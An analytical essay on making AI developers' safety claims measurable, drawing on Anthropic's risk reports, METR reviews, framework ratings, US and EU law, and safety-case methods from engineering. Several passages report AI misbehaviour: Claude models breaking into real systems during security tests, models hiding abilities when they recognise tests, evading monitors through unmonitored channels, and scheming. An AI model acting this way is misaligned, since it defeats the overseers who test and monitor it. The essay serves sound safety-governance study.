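Suppose the threshold is doubling a novice's chance of making a certain toxin, from 1% to 2%. A model that raises the chance to 1.9% is below the threshold. It adds about one success every 11 years if ten people a year attempt this with its help, but nine successes a year if 1,000 people do. A model above the threshold could be less dangerous than this one in either case if its safeguards stopped nearly everyone.

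In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July 2026. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

That threshold is roughly a doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was more likely to be too high than too low. The private version also acknowledged that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.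 The danger is presumably almost the same at 1.97 as at 2.03, but the claim to be below the threshold is true only at 1.97. Even with a numerical threshold, the company couldn't measure precisely enough to know whether its models were below it.

Developers can also rewrite a threshold. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, considers the new weapons threshold narrower, because it covers only models that substitute for scarce human experts. He expects developers to modify a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to be careful with an obviously risky model even if it is technically below the threshold. That may lead to sensible decisions, but if he is right, people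 outside the company can't infer much from being told that a model is below its threshold.

### A rating of twelve frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the AI risk organisation SaferAI rated the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each developer on each criterion.

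The criteria fall into four groups. The table shows the median score and the "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on each criterion.

| Group | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

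The overall ceiling is the plain average of the four group ceilings, so the groups apparently have equal weight. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and OpenAI scored 16% for setting one. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable conditions. Since defining a tolerance is only one part of one group, a company could score zero on it and lose less than a quarter of the total marks. The low marks for risk tolerance are therefore more informative than the overall scores for judging whether a top-level claim means anything.

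The frameworks also leave many decisions open. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and it isn't clear who makes the final decision. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments or made them less specific, without a clear explanation. If the frameworks stated a numerical risk tolerance, outsiders could notice such changes more easily by comparing the old number with the new one.

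The ratings cover what companies promise on paper, which may be more or less than what they do, and the scoring involves judgement, so a low score doesn't show that a company is careless. The benchmark comes from earlier work led by one of the raters, Siméon Campos, and a developer might reject the comparison with nuclear power. But the low marks for risk tolerance don't depend much on the choice of benchmark, since anyone can check that the frameworks don't include a number for it.

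### Claims that nobody can reproduce

Even a measurable claim is of limited use if only the company can check it. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls on a leading machine-learning conference to address this and divides safety claims into five types. The examples below are from the paper, slightly shortened.

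| Type of claim | Example | What outsiders usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts and the instructions to raters |
| Alignment reduction | Training reduces toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model and the test procedure |
| Red-team summary | External testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
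| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to bypass its rules | The attempts and the scoring rules |
| Risk-card summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion", because the claims with the greatest consequences tend to be the hardest to reproduce. For example, researchers can rerun an ordinary image-recognition benchmark themselves but can't retrace how a company concluded that a model's risk to society is low.

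Under the proposal, each paper would list its safety claims, with the scope of each and the material needed to check it. Authors would publish that material if doing so were safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors. If they could do neither, they could still describe the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or ready for release.

The last rule is the most useful one for top-level claims, because it makes authors weaken the conclusion when they withhold the evidence. But it would apply only to conference papers, and a developer can publish a risk report without going through a conference. Reproducibility also doesn't make up for a claim that states no threshold for acceptable risk. Suppose independent researchers confirm that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts. If it receives 10,000 such prompts a day, it will answer 600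 of them, and someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### What Anthropic meant by "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not pose a significant risk" of sabotage that could contribute to a catastrophe, and called this risk "very low but not negligible". In the spring, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than before. In August, it raised the rating to "low". Each new rating is higher than the last, but the wording is too vague to tell whether the risk grew by a tenth or a hundredfold.

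The August report does define the quantity that is supposed to be low. According to Mowshowitz, it is the total expected catastrophic harm, after precautions, from misaligned computations in the models. Anthropic divides most of this risk into three parts:

- misalignment that the company already knows about
- unknown misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it appears across a broad range of situations
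- unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

Each part is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would cause and by the fraction of that harm that precautions would fail to prevent. This is much clearer than "acceptably safe", since a critic can dispute one factor at a time. However, the factors are mostly expressed in words instead of numbers. Anthropic claims that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm if the misalignment had gone unnoticed.

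One reader might take these phrases to mean a 1% probability and a 70% chance of mitigation, which would make the chance of unmitigated misalignment 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Another might assume 5% and 50%, which gives 2.5%, about eight times as much. Both readings seem reasonable, and both readers would still have to guess how bad the catastrophe would be and where "low" ends.

The final step is also ambiguous. Anthropic concludes that its arguments imply a very low risk from the pathways it covers, but rates the risk as only low because it has become less certain. "Low" could mean that the company now expects more harm, or that it expects the same harm but trusts its evidence less. "Acceptably" is ambiguous in the same way. Mowshowitz also points out that the arguments could not have supported a better overall rating. One of the eight main claims is that the risk from deliberately engineered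 misalignment is low, and the overall risk can't be lower than the risk from one of its sources.

### Evidence that could have changed the verdict

The rating was falsifiable in practice, because evidence changed it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating from very low to low. In these incidents, Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

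The incidents are also evidence about whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. Anthropic argues, in part, that a model trying to cause serious harm would probably have to make several attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. If monitors have an independent 20% chance of catching each attempt, they have about a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20. But if every attempt goes through an unmonitored channel, they will catch none, however many the model makes.

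Anthropic found the first three incidents only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe. The wider search is reassuring about the past, but the seven-month delay in finding the fourth incident is a reason to doubt that monitoring would catch an attempt in time, even though the tests were unusual and the models ran without their normal cyber safeguards.

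Anthropic makes a more fundamental claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without being noticed. It acknowledges that if this is false, many of its other claims fail too. The claim is therefore a good one to test, and Anthropic has run several tests, including on whether models can disguise what they are doing or reason without writing their reasoning down.

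A model with covert capabilities might recognise a test and hide them. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has such capabilities, and that a model without them passes the tests 95% of the time. If a model with them would pass only 30% of the time, a pass should lower the reader's estimate to about 3%. If it would pass 90% of the time because it recognises the tests, the estimate should fall only to 9.5%. METR (2026) had already raised this as its main disagreement with the February report on Opus 4.6, arguing that awareness of being tested might weaken Anthropic's assessment. In another review, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion about risks from automated research.

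A rating can also depend on a safeguard that isn't working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the company retroactively raised its risk rating for the less novel chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". For 11 months, outsiders could not have discovered that an assumption behind the original rating was false.

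The August report doesn't specify what would change "low" to "moderate". Four break-ins and an 11-month gap in the filters were compatible with "low", and readers can't tell whether eight break-ins or a two-year gap would have been too.

### What METR agreed with

METR's best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. METR nevertheless called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

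Anthropic didn't state how much confidence its claim required, so METR could consistently endorse the conclusion and reject the argument for it. Someone who is 80% sure that a risk is low should agree with the claim as a best guess, but a 20% chance of being wrong is far too high when the risk is a catastrophe. A headline that METR "agreed the risk was low" would be accurate but omit most of what a regulator needs to know.

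METR also agreed, but Jurkovic and colleagues relied mainly on the limits of what the models could do, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. An inability argument gets weaker as models become more capable. If Anthropic's next model were twice as capable and equally well behaved, the company might reasonably keep its rating, but METR would have lost its main reason for agreeing.

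METR worked only from the internal version of the report and described its review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. The internal version contained examples that the public one omitted, and these led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

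Giving a reviewer more access does not always give the public more information. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

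### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring a risk acceptance criterion. Developers who sign its safety chapter must explain how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For four specified risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), they have to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. They must allow a safety margin and may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable.

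The code requires the tiers to be "measurable", but it defines them by model capabilities and makes risk estimates optional. A developer can therefore comply by setting a capability threshold, as long as it justifies why the risk is acceptable if the model stays below that threshold. The developer chooses its own criterion, as under the car industry's ISO 21448, but the requirement to justify it goes further than most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues rated.

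California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, precisely defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Anthropic (2026) recommended the same definition for wider use in a June policy paper. The definition would cover an attack of a listed kind that killed 300 people, which OpenAI's framework would not count as severe.

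SB 53 sets no acceptable probability for such an incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds and how they assess them. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. It is easier to violate a promise to pause if a model doubles a novice's success rate than a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that "the risk is low" was false if nobody had defined "low". Both rules give a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer vague wording.

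New York's RAISE Act nearly included a direct limit on risk. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", with critical harm defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The prohibition had the same problem as the safety definition for cars, since it did not quantify "unreasonable". But courts could have given the word a meaning over time, as they did for American vehicles. They have less occasion to decide how much risk is too much under a law that requires developers to publish and follow a framework.

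### Why developers use words

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends loose commitments as necessary for flexibility. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had criticised Anthropic for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk, and for writing a separate, weaker "compliance framework" with nothing binding on internal use of its models. Amodei answered that Anthropic had often made large sacrifices for safety, and that its strategy of raising standards across the industry works better if the company stays at the frontier.

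Developers have good reason not to fix every threshold years in advance, because a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. This need for flexibility does less to justify vagueness in a risk report, which covers known models at a known date. Anthropic could define "low" for the models of July 2026 and change the definition the following year.

Another reason not to give numbers is that they would be guesses. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus about how to manage these risks. METR reports that much of the evidence it saw about automated research had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. A developer that announced a 0.03% chance of catastrophe would be claiming a precision it doesn't have, and readers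 might trust the figure more than they should. This is the developers' best argument, but "very unlikely" is also a guess, and readers can't tell what probability the author has in mind. A wide range, such as 0.1% to 5%, would show the uncertainty better than either a single figure or a verbal estimate.

Developers also withhold details for security and commercial reasons. Anthropic described its redactions from METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". These reasons may justify hiding the questions in a weapons test or how quickly a technique improves a model, but they can't justify leaving "low" undefined, because a competitor would learn nothing about how to train a model from how much risk Anthropic will accept.

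## Narrower, measurable claims and what they cost

An AI developer that wanted to define "low" could borrow methods from industries that have put numbers in their safety claims for decades. These methods make a claim easier to test, but a testable claim usually covers less than people mean when they ask whether a system is safe.

### Failure targets

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, each with a band of failure rates. A table from Pepperl+Fuchs, which makes industrial sensors, gives the bands for safety functions needed no more than once a year. Level 2 covers functions whose probability of failing when needed is at least 1 in 1,000 but below 1 in 100.

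Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that to work out the target, engineers need to know how often the function will be called on and how often a failure would be tolerable. Suppose the shuttle needs its backup brake once every two years, and the town tolerates one collision from a failed backup brake every 400 years. The brake may then fail in one out of 200 emergencies, which is in the level 2 band. By the rule of three, 600 activations without a failure would support this with 95% confidence. That would take 1,200 years in service, but perhaps only a few weeks on a test track, if the staged emergencies resemble real ones.

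The claim "the brake meets level 1" is underspecified because the level's meaning depends on how often the function is used. For a rarely needed function, level 1 allows almost one failure in ten emergencies. For functions in more frequent use, the standard limits failures per hour, and level 1 means less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Scharpf (2019), in the mailing-list post *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, considers the hourly scale a better comparison for human drivers.

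According to ABB, a function must meet the standard's requirements for hardware architecture and design process as well as the numerical target. The target covers only one function, so a level 2 rating for a backup brake doesn't limit how many passengers fall. Industry's long use of these targets shows that they are practical, but not how many accidents they prevent.

### Confidence as a second number

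*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives the example of "95% confidence that the reliability is better than three nines". "Three nines" means that the system works at least 99.9% of the time, and the 95% is how confident people are of that. More testing can raise that confidence without any change to the 99.9%.

No single test can produce a confidence figure for a complicated argument. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, propose writing a separate confidence argument beside the safety argument. For each link in the safety argument, the writer explains why it should hold, what doubts remain and why they are small enough to accept. If a shuttle's safety argument cites a brake test, the confidence argument covers whether the testers followed the procedure. Hawkins and colleagues express confidence in words and leave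 quantification to those who favor it. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate numbers mainly for less critical systems and leftover doubts, and they don't think a single measurement can capture confidence.

### A branch for each criterion

A claim with a threshold and a confidence level may still leave out why the threshold is acceptable. The author can make the reason explicit by splitting the argument, directly below the top-level claim, into one branch for each risk acceptance criterion. For the shuttle's detection software, one branch could claim that the software misses fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, with a numerical limit. The other could claim that the remaining risk is ALARP.

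Each branch rules out cases that the other would allow. Software that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be the best anyone could build at a reasonable cost and still be far too dangerous. There might also be an obvious and cheap way to improve software that already meets the limit.

The division also shows what each piece of evidence is for. A final test on data that the engineers had never used supports the numerical branch. A record of improvements to the software, continued until further attempts hardly helped, supports the ALARP branch. If both kinds of evidence were under one heading, a reviewer could easily mistake a long list of improvements for proof that the software meets the limit.

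The ALARP branch is still open to dispute because engineers know little about which precautions work best for AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers make better decisions with this structure.

### Naming the refuting observation

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires developers to use safety performance indicators to keep checking a safety case after release. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a particular claim. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) warns against using the term for measurements unrelated to safety, such as ride quality.

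Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, explain that a claim is false if a measurement linked to it crosses its threshold. The claim can also be false when no threshold has been crossed, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. Carlson, in slides on automated driving, says only that the claim is "potentially invalid". This wording allows for a safe vehicle having an unlucky month, but it also lets an operator explain away a crossing. The operator could instead choose a threshold that a safe vehicle would hardly ever cross by chance, and promise to accept that the claim is false if the threshold is crossed.

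UL 4600 doesn't allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, such as injuries. They also need leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens. Suppose one in 20 of a shuttle's hard stops injures a passenger, and the operator claims less than one such injury per 100,000 km. The shuttle should then make fewer than 20 hard stops over that distance. If it makes 40, chance is a very poor explanation, because a shuttle that averaged 20 would make that many less than once in 10,000 trials. But 40 stops would cause only two injuries on average, and a shuttle at the claimed limit would have at least two about 26% of the time. Counting stops therefore reveals the problem much sooner than counting injuries.

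The operator can also plan responses in advance, such as slowing the shuttle, closing part of the route or stopping the service. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) proposes linking such measurements to the model engineers used to assess the risk.

Indicators have weaknesses too. A safety case may have too many claims to monitor them all, and a warning may come too late. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If somebody is hurt and no lower-level indicator gave a warning, the set of indicators was inadequate. Because UL 4600 leaves the choice of acceptable risk to the developer, the shuttle's operator could set its limit at 200 hard stops. Companies already use indicators, but Ratiu and colleagues consider the limitations of indicators poorly studied.

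### From "no unacceptable cyber risk" to a test score

AI developers need a way to connect a broad claim to the tests they can run. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives the first detailed template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. The template breaks the claim down in steps, and each step depends on a further premise.

| Step | Claim (shortened) | Premise needed to support the claim above |
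|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | Deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk | |
| Type of attack | The model doesn't help attackers with conventional cyberattacks | The developer would detect new kinds of attack and respond in time |
| Scenario | It can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure | The developer has tested the easiest dangerous scenarios |
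| Tasks | It can't beat an apprentice's score on two sets of hacking exercises | The exercises and the passing score reflect real attacks |
| Test method | It can't do so in automated tests with human oversight | The test methods cover the ways attackers would use the model |
| Result | It did not do so when tested | The testers brought out the model's full ability |

The exercises are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. The model either finds the text or doesn't, so anyone with the model and the exercises could easily check the last claim in the table and refute it if it were false.

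The top-level claim is still deliberately vague. Goemans and colleagues argue that nobody could yet evaluate a numerical risk threshold reliably, and that using one would suggest more rigour than the methods have. They accept that their wording leaves "significant room for interpretation". They also leave it to others to decide how much risk is acceptable given the model's benefits.

One of the weakest premises is that a model that fails the easiest scenarios will also fail harder ones. An AI model can be bad at an easy task and good at a hard one, whereas a person who fails beginners' exercises will almost certainly fail expert ones. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a related doubt about another inability argument. A model might use strategies no human would, so comparing it with people could understate the risk.

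Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a similar argument based on capability "red lines" and likewise doesn't claim that the sketch would be sufficient, even for near-future systems.

### An attempt to calculate confidence

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to this template to find out how confident a decision-maker could be in its top-level claim.

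They first expanded the part about new kinds of attack into a claim that the developer would detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. This allowed one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for switching the model off. Writing out these steps showed that the argument also needed the premise that no time would pass between them.

Barrett and colleagues then needed to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. They had no human experts available, so they had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, play 50 of them. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, this panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of a human forecasting site. The panel put seven of the defeaters between 62% and 73%,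 including 66% for the worry that evaluators under commercial pressure would choose biased tasks. It gave 19% to the eighth, that a model could hide its abilities even from testers who retrained it.

The panel gave similar answers each time, so the procedure is reproducible. The answers could still be wrong, because the panel is 50 copies of one model, all with the same blind spots.

The seven-day claim rested on seven elements, whose probabilities had to be combined. If the elements are independent and each has probability *p*, all of them hold with probability *p*⁷, so *p* has to be about 99.3% for an overall confidence of 95%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each element and gives almost the same answer, since 5% divided by seven is about 0.7%. A full safety case might have 70 elements, and each would then need a probability of about 99.93% for the same overall confidence.

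It is hard to imagine evidence that strong for some of these elements, such as the claim that the company's executives would really take a profitable model offline within a day. A more thorough argument also gets a lower score, because each additional premise adds some doubt. The risk from unknown kinds of attack is hard to estimate too. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the numbers are useful mainly for comparing arguments, and that the calculated confidence in a full case could easily fall to zero. In a study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical confidence and only one had a positive view.

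The attempt still improved the argument by exposing missing premises and helping to rank the doubts. With made-up probabilities, settling the doubt about detecting attacks raised confidence by 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the doubt about executives. Barrett and colleagues also wrote a checklist that warns of equivocation, such as when "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the evidence. They suggested a better top-level claim, that the probability of cyber misuse causing more than a stated financial loss or number of deaths is no more than a stated percentage. They tried all this on a fragment with hypothetical details, so it hasn't yet been part of a real release decision.

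### When the model becomes able

An inability argument holds only while the model can't do the harmful thing. After Claude models broke into systems during security tests, Anthropic could hardly argue that those models are incapable of a cyberattack.

The same problem affects Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that some abilities that would invalidate the argument, such as a model's awareness of its situation, also make a product more useful, so the company is working to increase them. The reviewers wanted the safety case to state what behaviour would show that it no longer held. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, which builds on the same case, relied heavily on safeguards instead and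 found "a strong case for removing the inability related branch".

Developers can also make measurable claims about safeguards, such as the share of attacks a monitor catches. But these claims have to stay true when people try to get around the safeguards.

### Two claims rewritten

The shuttle's original claim was that it is "acceptably safe to operate". A measurable version could read:

> The operator is 95% confident that the shuttle will injure fewer than six people in the two years after approval. This claim covers up to 200,000 km of daylight running between the station and the hospital with software release 3.1. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists count as injured if the hospital decides they needed medical treatment. At the sixth injury, the operator will withdraw the claim and suspend the service.

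A new trial with two injuries in 300,000 km would be just enough to support this confidence, if injuries occur independently and conditions stay the same. The claim is about the actual number of injuries, so it doesn't matter whether the sixth was bad luck.

For an AI model, "no unacceptable cyber risk" could become:

> For six months after release, version 2 of the model will raise the share of technical non-experts who can break into a specified test network within a week by less than 10 percentage points, compared with similar people using a search engine without AI. The claim covers use with web access and coding tools, and with safeguards off. The developer is 95% confident in the claim and will withdraw it if an independent trial with at least 100 people in each group finds a rise of 10 points or more.

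If 10 of 100 people succeeded with the search engine and 12 of 100 with the model, the 95% upper confidence limit on the increase in the success rate would be about 9 percentage points, so the trial would support the claim. A model that could break into the network by itself would fail the test.

### Whether to deploy

Neither claim settles whether to deploy the system. The town still has to decide whether five injuries in two years are acceptable, and somebody has to judge how much danger a 9-point rise would create.

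The review of DeepMind's argument found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the company's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Even the second claim might not rule out severe harm, because severe harm can happen without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the argument to decide on deployment.

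Defenders of narrow claims can answer that "acceptably safe" never settled the question either, because it hid a value judgement. With a narrow claim, the engineers predict the risk and the town decides whether to accept it. This is a better division of work as long as nobody presents the narrow claim as the decision.

### Adding the claims together

A developer can try to cover more by making many narrow claims, but these support a broad claim only with a further premise. Goemans and colleagues state explicitly that the developer must have identified all the major areas of risk, and that the acceptable risks in each must not add up to an unacceptable total. Some dangers may also fall between the areas, such as a person misusing a misaligned model, an example given by the reviewers of DeepMind's argument.

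The remedy is to set a limit on total risk first, then divide it among the causes. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 highly recommends adding up a vehicle's risks. The shuttle's operator could divide its limit of 3 injuries per 100,000 km into 1 for hard braking, 0.5 for doors, 0.5 for collisions and 1 for unforeseen causes. If injuries from unforeseen causes exceed their share, the hazard list was less complete than the operator assumed. This is harder for AI because nobody has agreed on a total.

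### False precision and gamed measurements

A number can look more certain than it is. A reader who sees "95% confident" may not realise that the figure came from a simulated panel of experts. But a rough number can be good enough for a decision. If estimates of the yearly chance of a catastrophe range from 0.01% to 1%, they are precise enough to show that a model meets a limit of 5%, but not whether it meets a limit of 0.1%. With a published range, readers can check whether the decision would be the same at both ends.

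People may also improve the measured result instead of safety. The shuttle's operator could reduce hard stops by making the detection software less sensitive. Fewer passengers would fall, but the shuttle would hit more pedestrians. An AI developer could choose exercises that its model happens to fail, or train the model to do badly on them while it remained capable of similar attacks.

Using several measurements helps if cheating can't easily improve them all at once. TRL, a British transport research organisation, considers a single measure based on traffic safety statistics insufficient for automated vehicles and recommends combining leading and lagging indicators. For the shuttle, the town could limit both hard stops and late detections of pedestrians. Making the software less sensitive would then reduce hard stops but increase late detections. UL 4600 also highly recommends comparing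 the harm predicted from leading indicators with the harm that followed. For AI, an outside body could choose the exercises and keep them secret until the test. The developer then couldn't train on those specific exercises, though it could still guess what kind to expect.
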